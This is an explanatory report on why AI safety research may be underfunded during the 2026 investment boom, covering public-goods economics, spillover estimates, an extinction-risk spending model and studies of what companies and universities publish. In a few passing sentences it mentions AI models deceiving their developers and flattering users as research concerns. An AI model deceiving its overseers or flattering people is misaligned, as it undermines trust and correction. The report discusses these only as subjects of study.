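# Which AI Safety Research Gets Too Little Funding During an Investment Boom

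## What does it mean for safety research to be underfunded?

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. The harms range from a defendant held in jail because a risk score was wrong to a pandemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help. Universities, charities, government institutes and AI companies all do some of this research, and people in all of them often say that it gets too little money. That complaint can mean several different things, and it is easy to make during a boom, when almost any budget looks small beside what companies spend on AI itself.

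Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plan to put as much as $828 billion into capital spending (data centers, chips and other equipment) in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the figure for the first four companies at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago. These are whole capital budgets, not research budgets, and some of the money pays for things other than AI. They show how big the boom is but are a poor guide to how much safety research there ought to be.

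People often describe a surge like this as the first half of a hype cycle, in which attention and investment in a technology rise sharply and then fall. The term as used here implies nothing about whether the technology works. During the dot-com boom, for example, investors put large sums into internet companies in the late 1990s and share prices collapsed from 2000, but the internet kept growing. Self-driving cars went through something similar. Thais (2024) recalls in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that Elon Musk of Tesla called the problem almost solved in 2015, and that a backlash later led some commentators to dismiss the technology. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

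Thais uses "hype" more narrowly, for claims about AI that lack experimental or theoretical support. Such claims still circulate, but AI's progress in 2026 is real. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that revenues from the most capable models grew by over 400% in a year.

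The signs are mixed on whether investment will fall. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months. But the companies' spending plans had barely changed by then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four largest companies' plans for the year at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October.

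### Who gains from a piece of research

Economists call something a public good when one person's use does not use it up and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for the tenth passer-by as well as for the first, and its owner cannot switch it off only for people who did not pay. The word "public" is misleading because the definition has little to do with who provides the good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out. A street lamp put up by a residents' association is still a public good, while a state railway is not, because it can turn away people without tickets.

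A published technique for working out what goes on inside an AI model is close to a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and adds that intellectual property may restrict such knowledge for a time, though it tends to spread through the field eventually. The inputs to the research are different, because two teams cannot use the same chip or researcher at the same time.

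Blomquist and colleagues also describe an in-between case, club goods, which many people can use at once but which an owner can withhold, such as a satellite network. A safety technique that a company keeps to itself is a club good, because everyone inside the company can use it but outsiders can't. A company might therefore spend heavily on safety and still add little to what the rest of the world knows.

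A spillover is a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it. When a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbor's apple trees, the neighbor gets more apples without paying for the pollination. Similarly, when a company makes its language model less likely to produce abuse or false information, other firms build products on that model, and their customers get a safer product too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain mathematically and finds that the language model's developer may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value of the improvement.

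The private return on research is what its funder gains from it, and the social return is what everyone gains, including the funder. A flu shot, for example, protects both the person who pays for it and the people that person would have infected. Suppose an AI developer spends $1 million on a new test for dangerous behavior. The test saves the developer $600,000 in later repairs and saves other developers and the public another $3 million. The private return is $0.60 per dollar spent, and the social return is $3.60. A developer that considers only its own finances will not pay for the test, even though the total savings would far exceed the cost.

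The numbers in that example are invented, but a gap of this kind appears in company data. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen estimate that the social return to an extra dollar of corporate research and development (R&D) is about four times the private return, up from about three times in earlier estimates. Their data run to 2015 and cover corporate research in general, so the ratio for safety research could be well above or well below that average.

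### What "too little" compares

A field is underfunded when another dollar spent on it would benefit society more than the same dollar spent elsewhere. The size of its budget doesn't show whether this is true. A field that gets $5 million a year may already have enough to fund every good project, while a field that gets $5 billion may leave projects unfunded that would prevent losses far larger than their cost.

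Economists run this test for research as a whole by estimating its rate of return. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) describe estimates ranging from 30% to over 100%, which seem to show that the private sector invests too little in research. Newer theories of economic growth had cast doubt on that interpretation, but Jones and Williams worked through the mathematics and concluded that the estimates were, if anything, too low.

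Estimates of the social value of R&D are still rough, even for the kind of research that economists have studied longest. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives estimates of between £5 and £20 for each £1 spent. The value of AI safety research is harder to estimate because much of it comes from preventing accidents and attacks, and nobody can count how many a given grant prevented.

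### Three complaints that sound alike

Calling safety research underfunded can mean that the total is too small, that the money goes to the wrong areas, or that the money exists but the field cannot spend it well. All three appear in the Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues write that investment in AI's capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and they list the research in each area that experts judge most urgent. They also write that the science of child safety, which includes stopping software that fabricates nude images of real children, is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards.

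Showing that total funding is too small requires an estimate of what another $100 million would buy and what that would be worth. Direct estimates are rare, so people use stand-ins, such as the number of strong proposals that funders reject only for lack of money. Comparing safety spending with capabilities spending is a weak stand-in, because the ratio alone doesn't show that safety gets too little. Car makers spend far more on the rest of the car than on the brakes, and that doesn't mean the brakes are bad. Economic theory gives a better reason to suspect a shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that there is probably too little exploratory safety research because it costs a lot up front and much of the benefit goes to others. This argument doesn't establish how large the shortfall is.

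Money could be going to the wrong areas even if the total were right. Showing this requires a count of spending by area and a judgment about what one more dollar would achieve in each. Funders usually divide that judgment into neglectedness, which is how little money and effort an area receives relative to what it could use well, and tractability, which is how much progress extra money would produce. An area can have little funding and few researchers because nobody has a promising idea in it, so low spending alone doesn't show that more money would help.

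Funders also need to know what would happen without them. Bengio and colleagues call worries about the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a leading obstacle to their use in the economy. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to do research on making agents more reliable themselves, and a charity that pays for the same work may change very little.

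The field may instead have plenty of money but lack something else. Economists would say that it has reached its absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can spend well given its people and organizations. Evidence of this, rather than of a shortage of money, would include unspent grants, jobs that stay open for a year, and funders approving weaker proposals as their budgets grow. A related problem in child safety is that companies do not use the research that exists. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

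The remedy depends on which complaint is true. If the total is too small, funders need to add money, and if it is badly divided, they need to redistribute it. A shortage of researchers requires training and new organizations, which take years to build, and getting unused safeguards adopted may require a law. More than one complaint can be true at once. A field might need ten times its present budget and still waste most of the money if it all arrived next spring.

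### Audits, privacy and interpretability

Three kinds of research come up often in lists of neglected work, and they differ enough to make a useful test of the claim.

Courts and police forces use algorithms for tasks such as estimating how likely a defendant is to be arrested again before trial, or matching a face from a camera to a name. In an algorithm audit, someone other than the system's maker tests its accuracy, errors and effects. The auditor usually reports how often the system is wrong, for which groups of people, and what happened to them. Thais gives the example of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two outside researchers who found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition products. Their study pushed the companies to make the products safer.

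Privacy-preserving machine learning covers methods for training or using models without exposing individuals' data. Several hospitals might train a shared model on their scans without handing the scans over. Or a developer might add a measured amount of random noise during training, so that the model barely depends on any one patient's data. Research in this area produces working methods, often released as free software, ideally with a mathematical limit on how much anyone could learn about a single person.

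Interpretability is research on what goes on inside a model and why it produces its outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model spreads information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, so researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. A finished result might be an explanation of one behavior that is good enough to predict the effect of altering the model's inner workings, or a tool that detects a warning sign in the model's internal activity. Current techniques rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

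### Whose safety

In this report, "safety research" means any research that reduces harm from AI, from wrongful detention to catastrophe. It includes audits of bail algorithms, though someone who does them might not call the work safety research. Two of the field's main surveys are narrower. The International AI Safety Report of Bengio and colleagues covers risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and the 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included. The Singapore Consensus deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, which leaves out a simple program that scores defendants. A funder who looked for gaps only in these two documents would probably miss criminal-justice audits, however little money they received. Blomquist and colleagues take a broader view and count systemic bias and privacy violations as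 safety problems alongside longer-term risks to human control.

People who study discrimination and people who study catastrophic risk often disagree about which funding gaps matter most. Discrimination researchers can point to harm that is already happening, often to people with little power to object. Catastrophic-risk researchers study very large harms, such as mass-casualty attacks or the loss of control over AI, and they argue that even a small chance of such a harm outweighs many other concerns. The two groups could agree on every budget figure and still disagree about which one is too low. Some research would serve both groups. A method that reliably showed why a model gave a certain answer could help a defendant challenge a risk score and help a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, check whether its newest system is deceiving it.

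## Why would companies spend too little on research that benefits everyone?

A company that cares only about profit will pay for research until the next dollar earns it less than a dollar back. Suppose an AI lab is deciding how much to spend testing a new model for ways fraudsters could misuse it. The first $1 million of testing saves the lab $4 million in later repairs and lost customers, and the second saves it $2 million. A third would save it only $800,000, so the lab stops after spending $2 million. That third $1 million would also have saved the public $3 million in fraud losses, but the lab would get none of that.

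Two economists at RAND, an American research institute, built a theory of research funding on this gap. Richard Nelson set out an early version in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). He argued that if a company can predict what a project will produce and collect its full value through sales, it will do about as much of that work as society would want. Basic research usually meets neither condition, because nobody knows in advance what it will produce, and a discovery may be useful mainly in industries where the company sells nothing.

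Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect too little research from private companies. First, research is risky, and a company can't easily insure itself against failure because an insurance payout would give it less reason to succeed. Second, the company can't charge everyone who benefits. In Arrow's example, tests reveal that a metal resists high heat. The tests benefit every manufacturer who then uses the metal for that purpose and every inventor who goes on to test similar metals, but no patent system could trace them all and make them pay. Third, knowledge costs little to share once it exists, so society gains most when it is free, but any price that rewards the inventor keeps some people from using the invention.

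Knowledge is also hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. If a lab tried to sell a rival its method for detecting deceptive models, explaining the method well enough to prove that it works would give most of it away. Arrow expected the shortfall in spending to be larger for basic research, since its results are mainly useful for doing more research and their value is hard to predict.

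In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson had worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. Only one person can eat a given slice of bread, so each buyer compares the price with their own benefit. Everyone can use the same published safety test, so the benefits to all of them count. Samuelson's condition adds up what one more unit is worth to each person (the marginal benefit, or MB) and sets the total equal to what that unit costs (the marginal cost, or MC):

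MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

In the fraud example, suppose a fourth $1 million of testing would be worth $300,000 to the lab and $1.2 million to the public, while a fifth would be worth $100,000 to the lab and $500,000 to the public. Only the fourth is worth buying for society, so society would want $4 million of testing, twice what the lab pays for.

### Five labs and one safety method

Some projects produce nothing unless they are fully funded. For example, a safety method might cost $10 million to develop and be worth $3 million to each of five labs and $50 million to everyone else. No lab will pay for it alone, because that lab would lose $7 million. If the five split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $1 million ahead. Society as a whole gains $65 million, or $55 million after the cost.

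The labs may still fail to make the deal. If one drops out, the other four can pay $2.5 million each and still profit, and the dropout gets the method for free once they publish it. Every lab would like to benefit without paying, which economists call free riding. But if two drop out, the project fails because the method is worth only $9 million in total to the remaining three, less than its $10 million cost.

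If the method also improved one lab's product, making it worth $12 million to that lab, the lab would pay the whole $10 million and come out $2 million ahead. The project would then happen, even though its total value to society would have risen only from $65 million to $74 million.

Training from human feedback followed a similar path. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety work, because it let people teach a system a goal they could recognize but couldn't write down as a formula. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small language model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that wasn't. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT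 later that year. By then the method was very valuable to any company that sold a chatbot, and rivals adopted it too.

In 2017, though, nobody could have put a reliable price on it. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and DeepMind belonged to Google, which could afford to wait years for a return. Commercial funding arrived once the method improved a product, as Nelson and Arrow would have predicted, but it covered only part of the work on safety. A rater may reward an answer that sounds right but is wrong, and if customers can't tell either, the company loses few sales by not fixing the fault.

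### Safety as a global public good

Governments, like labs, can leave the spending to others. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety with a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, which benefit people everywhere whether or not their governments helped to pay. The United States or China might still fund safety research purely to protect its own citizens, just as one lab would pay $10 million by itself, and the rest of the world would benefit too. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for cases like this, in which somebody gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever the others do. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also race each other, which would undo some of the benefit.

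Sharing safety results isn't always wise, although calling safety a global public good suggests that everyone should do it. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Human-feedback training improved both safety and capability, and a country that shares such a method may strengthen a military rival. Other safety work requires access to very capable models, which only a few companies and governments have.

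Calling safety research a public good can also blur who is responsible for it. Clean air is a public good, but most people think a factory that pollutes it should pay for the filter. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that broad cooperation on AI should not excuse the leading developers and governments from responsibility, because they have far more influence over the risk than anyone else. So even where safety research is a public good, taxpayers shouldn't necessarily fund all of it.

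### What economists have measured

Arrow thought that funders probably had no better option than to estimate the future returns on research from past returns, and he warned that even this would be hard. Economists have since made many such estimates.

A company's research gives other companies ideas, but it also takes their customers. If the second effect were larger, companies could be doing too much research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how similar firms were in the technologies they patented and the products they sold. A firm is probably picking up ideas if it does better when a technologically similar firm in another market spends more on research, and probably losing customers if its value falls when a direct competitor spends more. The study also used changes in federal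 and state tax incentives, which alter research budgets for reasons that have little to do with a firm's prospects. It found that the flow of ideas was the larger effect, and that the social return was at least twice the private return.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) updated the earlier study, covering 1,985 American firms instead of 705. It estimated the return on extra research at 58% for society and 14% for the firm that pays for it, which is the source of the four-to-one ratio. Spillovers appeared to rise during the digital boom of 1995–2004 and then fell back.

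According to a review by Innovation Growth Lab, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compared actual economic growth with a hypothetical world in which innovation had stopped and living standards stayed flat. They divided the difference by total spending on innovation and estimated a benefit of about $13.30 per dollar, or more than $20 when they included longer lives and benefits abroad. The same review covers a study by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan of US Department of Energy grants to small businesses, which found that for each patent a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced about three more. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, reports that Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate a social return of 140% to 210% on US government research outside defense.

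These figures make it likely that companies underinvest in research generally, but they are much weaker evidence about AI safety. The company studies detect spillovers through patents, sales and share prices, and a published safety method may not show up in any of these. The studies also mostly count benefits to other firms, whereas a safer model may benefit people who never buy anything from an AI company. Both points suggest that the ratio for safety could be well above four to one.

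The ratio of social to private returns could also be lower for safety research. If a safety method mainly helps its developer release a product sooner, the developer may collect most of the gain. The ratio also doesn't show whether a project is worth doing. Research that returns 8 cents per dollar to society and 2 cents to the company has a ratio of four to one but is still a waste of money. Innovation Growth Lab found no agreed way to measure social benefits beyond the usual economic ones, so a precise figure for safety is unlikely soon.

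### How much would society pay to avoid extinction?

Data on past research can't show what it is worth to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), instead starts from the value people place on staying alive. Existential risk here means the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. As a rough comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, the economy's annual output, in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

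In the model, a typical person chooses between consuming and paying to reduce a single extinction risk that arrives in ten years. The main version assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody does anything and that unlimited spending could eliminate half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that preventable part. People care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations. On these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

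| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending could eliminate 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the preventable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| The risk arrives in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

Sometimes the best amount to spend is zero. In the model, a person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing the preventable half of a 1% risk is worth 120 × 1% × 0.5, or 0.6 years of GDP. Multiplying that by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) gives 3. When this product is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. With a risk of 0.1%, the product is 0.3, so a purely selfish society would spend nothing.

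Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The right amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

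The assumed 1% risk is below the median AI researcher's estimate in a survey that Jones cites, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The main weakness is the assumption about how well spending works. Jones had no data on how much risk a billion dollars removes, so the random runs cover everything from no effect to almost complete success. Using the standard value of a life is also questionable, because agencies apply that figure to small risks to individuals, not to the end of humanity.

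The model also covers every way to reduce the risk, including guarding labs against theft and preparing for engineered pandemics, so research might deserve only a small part of the money. The calculation is a strong argument for finding out what works, but it can't justify giving researchers a particular sum next year.

One reason companies won't spend such amounts voluntarily is that their owners' lives are only a tiny fraction of what would be lost in an extinction. Jones concludes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

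### Why labs pay for some of it anyway

Labs have reasons to fund safety research besides what they gain through their products, and some spend a good deal on research that they then publish. The simple version of the theory leaves out these other reasons.

Reputation gives companies a reason to fund some research that benefits everyone. Customers may leave a company whose chatbot harms people, and good scientists prefer to work where they can publish. *Basic Research As Signal*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a Microsoft research lab in China that improved the company's image and ranked in polls as China's top employer for computer scientists. Hanson argues that basic research would continue without government or charity funding because it is a way to show off ability. If he is right, labs will fund more public research than the spillover argument predicts, though they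 may favor work that impresses other scientists over work that prevents the most harm.

AI labs also share part of their reputation with the rest of their industry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt every company that wanted to build reactors in the United States. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an AI accident on that scale would do the same to AI developers. A lab that prevents such an accident therefore protects its rivals, who pay nothing for it, and a careful lab can still be hurt by a rival's accident.

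Liability can make a lab bear the losses it causes other people. If courts would make a lab pay $9 million for harms that the $10 million method would have prevented, the method is worth $12 million to that lab instead of $3 million, and the lab funds it. But a company can't pay more than it has. A lab with $100 billion in assets loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that markets and liability together work fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, but less well for catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

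Regulation can make companies work on safety. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Rules like this create demand for safety tests, but a company can often comply by using existing tests. It has less reason to invent a better one, especially if the better test would find more problems that it must then fix.

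Founders' values also affect how much companies spend on safety research. Some people start or join AI companies because they worry about the technology, and they may pay for research that loses money. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. How far a company can act on such values depends partly on its competitors.

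Competition often weakens these motives. Jones, in the interview with Gilson, describes the race between labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each lab expects that if it slowed down to do more safety work, the others would continue, so the danger would remain and it would lose its lead. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can even conclude that racing is the responsible choice. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, adds that companies gain from moving fast while the public isn't paying attention, because governments will find it harder to impose strict rules once banks, armies and power grids depend on the companies' systems. This incentive should fade as public scrutiny grows, but the pressure from competitors would remain.

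A lab that keeps its safety method secret can use it to win customers, which gives the lab more reason to develop the method. But the other four labs in the example then get nothing, and the public loses whatever part of the $50 million depended on those labs using it. Arrow made the general point that the more successfully a company keeps the value of an invention for itself, the less everyone else uses the invention.

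### Which safety research the argument covers

Labs are most likely to spend too little on research when they would find it hard to earn anything from the result. A general theory of why models deceive people might take a decade, help every developer equally and never appear in a product. Labs probably also underfund research on disasters that would mostly harm people who aren't their customers, since they would gain only part of the benefit of preventing them through higher sales and fewer lawsuits.

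The argument that companies spend too little is weak for research that customers will pay for. A business that buys an AI system to handle its invoices wants it to follow instructions, keep company data private and make few mistakes. Labs that fail at this lose contracts. Some of the benefit still spreads to other firms, so private spending could be a little low, but it won't be close to zero.

Many projects fall between these cases. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) largely stood by his 1959 paper but admitted he had drawn too sharp a line between basic and practical work. Much of the most useful science, including cancer research and computer science, is aimed from the start at both deep understanding and a practical problem. Research on how language models work is often like this. A lab may fund it to fix a bug and discover something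 that matters to everyone, so the label "basic research" is a poor guide to whether companies will fund it.

Nelson also came to think that economists rely too much on market failure to explain who does research. Universities do more than fill the gaps companies leave. They have their own traditions, train new researchers and have stronger reasons to publish what they find. A safety project might therefore belong in a university even if a company would pay for it, because the company might keep the results secret.

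Spillovers don't explain every gap, because companies can also have a reason to avoid research that might hurt their own business. A company that sells risk scores to courts could lose business if an outside test shows that the scores are often wrong, so it has a reason to avoid the test even if it is cheap and no competitor would benefit. Paying the company to do more research wouldn't solve that problem, because outside testers need the money and the access.

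The theory predicts what companies will leave undone, but Samuelson's condition applies to total funding from all sources. If labs spend $20 million less on a problem than society would want and foundations already provide that $20 million, the problem isn't underfunded.

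## What does an investment boom do to the choice of research topics?

An investment boom increases total funding for AI research, and some of the extra money goes to safety research. But budgets can grow much faster than the number of people able to do the work. Training a researcher takes years, so a company that doubles its research budget this year will mostly hire people who were already working on something else. Some kinds of safety research could therefore lose people during a boom even while AI research as a whole grows.

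### Two teams and two problems

Suppose there are only two research teams and two problems. The first problem is how to make an AI agent reliable enough to work unsupervised, and solving it is worth $70 million. The second is how to tell when a hospital's chatbot gives worse advice to some patients than to others, and solving it is worth $50 million. A team working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem. If both teams work on the same problem, the chance that it gets solved rises only to 60%, because they would try many of the same ideas. The team that solves a problem collects its full value, and two rival teams are equally likely to win.

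At these values, the two teams work on different problems. The chatbot team expects to earn $25 million. If it joined its rival on the agent problem, it would expect only $21 million, which is half of 60% of $70 million.

Now a boom raises the value of the agent problem to $100 million. Joining the rival pays $30 million, so the chatbot team switches.

| Expected value of the work, $ million | Agent problem | Chatbot problem | Total |
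|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom, one team on each | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| During the boom, both teams on agents | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| During the boom, if the teams had stayed apart | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The agent problem is worth $30 million more than it was, yet the two teams together produce no more than before. The team that switched expects to earn $30 million, but $20 million of that comes from its rival, whose expected earnings fall from $50 million to $30 million.

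Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, generalize this to many researchers and many problems. In their model, an area is "hot" if it offers a high return per researcher, because the prize is large or the problem is easy. Researchers keep entering a hot area until the average researcher there earns no more than elsewhere. That is more entry than is best for society, because the last person to join adds much less than the average. This overcrowding happens even if researchers collect the full social value of their discoveries, so it is separate from the spillovers that make companies spend too little on research overall.

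Crowding gets worse when researchers can return to a problem later. In the paper's example, two researchers choose between a problem worth 3 and a problem worth 1. One researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. With only one round of research, society gets 1.5 on average whether they split up or not. If both can work on whatever is left in a second round, society does slightly better if they split up at the start, getting about 2.55 on average instead of 2.50. But each researcher expects 1.25 from joining the other on the better problem and only about 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so neither will take it. A researcher who did would leave better problems for the next round but would have to share that benefit with the rival, and with hundreds of rivals would get almost none of it.

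Moving between topics also takes effort. When one team solves a popular problem, everyone else who was working on it has to learn a new area, so the total effort grows with the number of researchers who have to move.

How much this matters depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers never change topic, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best division of researchers would produce at most about 20% more value than competition does. If new problems keep arriving and switching is costly, competition might achieve only 28% of the possible value. They describe both figures as back-of-the-envelope. Their model also fixes the number of researchers, but a long boom trains new ones, which should ease the shortage in less popular areas.

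Patents don't solve the crowding problem, since they reward whoever finds a solution and nobody owns the research question. Extra money for less profitable topics could help, as it has with drugs for rare diseases. But prizes and academic careers can make crowding worse if they draw researchers to the same few famous questions.

### When the popular area is the wrong one

In that model the hot areas should be popular, but slightly less popular than they are. A market can also favor an area that society would rather see shrink. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives several reasons and concentrates on two that economists can measure. Companies don't pay for all the harm their products do, so the profit from research on a polluting engine overstates its value to society. Companies also prefer products that sell for far more than they cost to make, and treatments for people who are already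 ill tend to have higher markups than prevention.

Acemoglu used patents and medical papers to estimate how research responds to market conditions, then added estimates of harms and markups. In his main estimates, the socially ideal ratio of automation technology to other technology is 18% lower than the ratio the market produces. The ideal ratio is 57% lower for curative to preventive medicine, and 56% lower for fossil-fuel to clean technology in the car industry. The car figure counts only climate damage to the United States, and counting damage worldwide lowers the ideal amount of fossil-fuel technology almost to zero. He presents these results as suggestive because the estimates of harms and markups are uncertain.

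These numbers aren't about AI safety, but similar incentives exist there. A companion chatbot that keeps a teenager talking for hours earns its maker subscription money, while the teenager and the family bear most of any harm. The company has more reason to study what keeps people talking than dependence.

Researchers may also follow one another into a topic without much regard for profit. Acemoglu suspects that people in AI put too much effort into matching human performance and too little into tools that help people do their jobs. He leaves open whether this bias exists, and he grants that it is hard to tell a fad from a good idea at the time. Officials could be even worse than the market at choosing research topics, so he focuses on distortions they could measure without predicting which topics will succeed.

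Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, add that companies racing each other pursue easy discoveries that are worth less, and also take on hard ones when they can keep more of the value. An AI lab in such a race might patch a known way of tricking its model rather than study why such tricks work.

### What companies and universities publish

The most direct evidence about safety topics comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers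 on safety and reliability, and the model sorted them into eight areas. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

The companies' safety work was concentrated on the period before a product's release. Most of it dealt with testing models or with alignment, meaning training a model to do what people intend. Universities were much more prominent in research on bias, and the study concludes that corporate attention to bias and other problems of models in use has waned. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with the high-risk topics that the researchers searched for, some of which appear here:

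| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 6 | 16 |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| All generative AI research | 1,527 | 3,578 |

The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. The exception was false statements and coding errors, a topic to which companies gave about twice the share of their papers that universities did, as one would expect if customers pay for accuracy. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

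These results describe the mix of safety research. The companies were not neglecting safety in general, since it made up 16% of their papers and 12% of the universities'. The gap between 4% and 6% is also small. Universities published little on high-risk uses too, so the profit motive can't be the whole reason. One likely cause is that the companies hold the chat logs and incident reports that outsiders would need. Strauss and colleagues also point to the influence of people who worry about existential risk and see the model itself as the main danger. If they are right, part of the shift reflects a sincere view about which harms are worst, and that part might have happened without a boom.

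The counts are rough. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The study also classified some papers on flattery as alignment research. One table lists 8,261 papers as "all" generative AI research, but the study's total of 9,439 adds the safety papers to that number, so either the label is wrong or the total counts some papers twice. In either case, companies devote the larger share of their papers to safety.

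An older comparison, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It analyzed more than 6 million papers and 32 million patent citations and found that most AI companies did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. The leading companies published far less of this research than ordinary AI research, and on a narrower set of topics. Corporate patents rarely cited it.

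Paper counts leave out research that companies don't publish. Published output in the Strauss sample fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so secrecy is unlikely to explain all of the drop. The study also left out system cards, the reports that labs release alongside new models, which often describe safety tests. A company might therefore be doing a good deal of work on medical errors or persuasion that paper counts miss, though outsiders couldn't check that work or build on it.

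### Has AI research become narrower?

Safety is a small part of AI research, and researchers have also measured whether the field as a whole is concentrating on fewer topics. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to sort AI papers from a large online archive into hundreds of topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread and how much the topics differed. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units on huge amounts of data, took off in 2012. On most measures, variety grew strongly after that but stopped growing from 2017, even as the number of papers soared. This is a weaker result than the word "narrowing" suggests.

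Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company samples covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendations and computer chips, and universities more about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon ranked among the narrowest organizations, next to Google and Microsoft. Those rankings have wide margins of error, but they suggest that prestigious universities also concentrate on popular topics.

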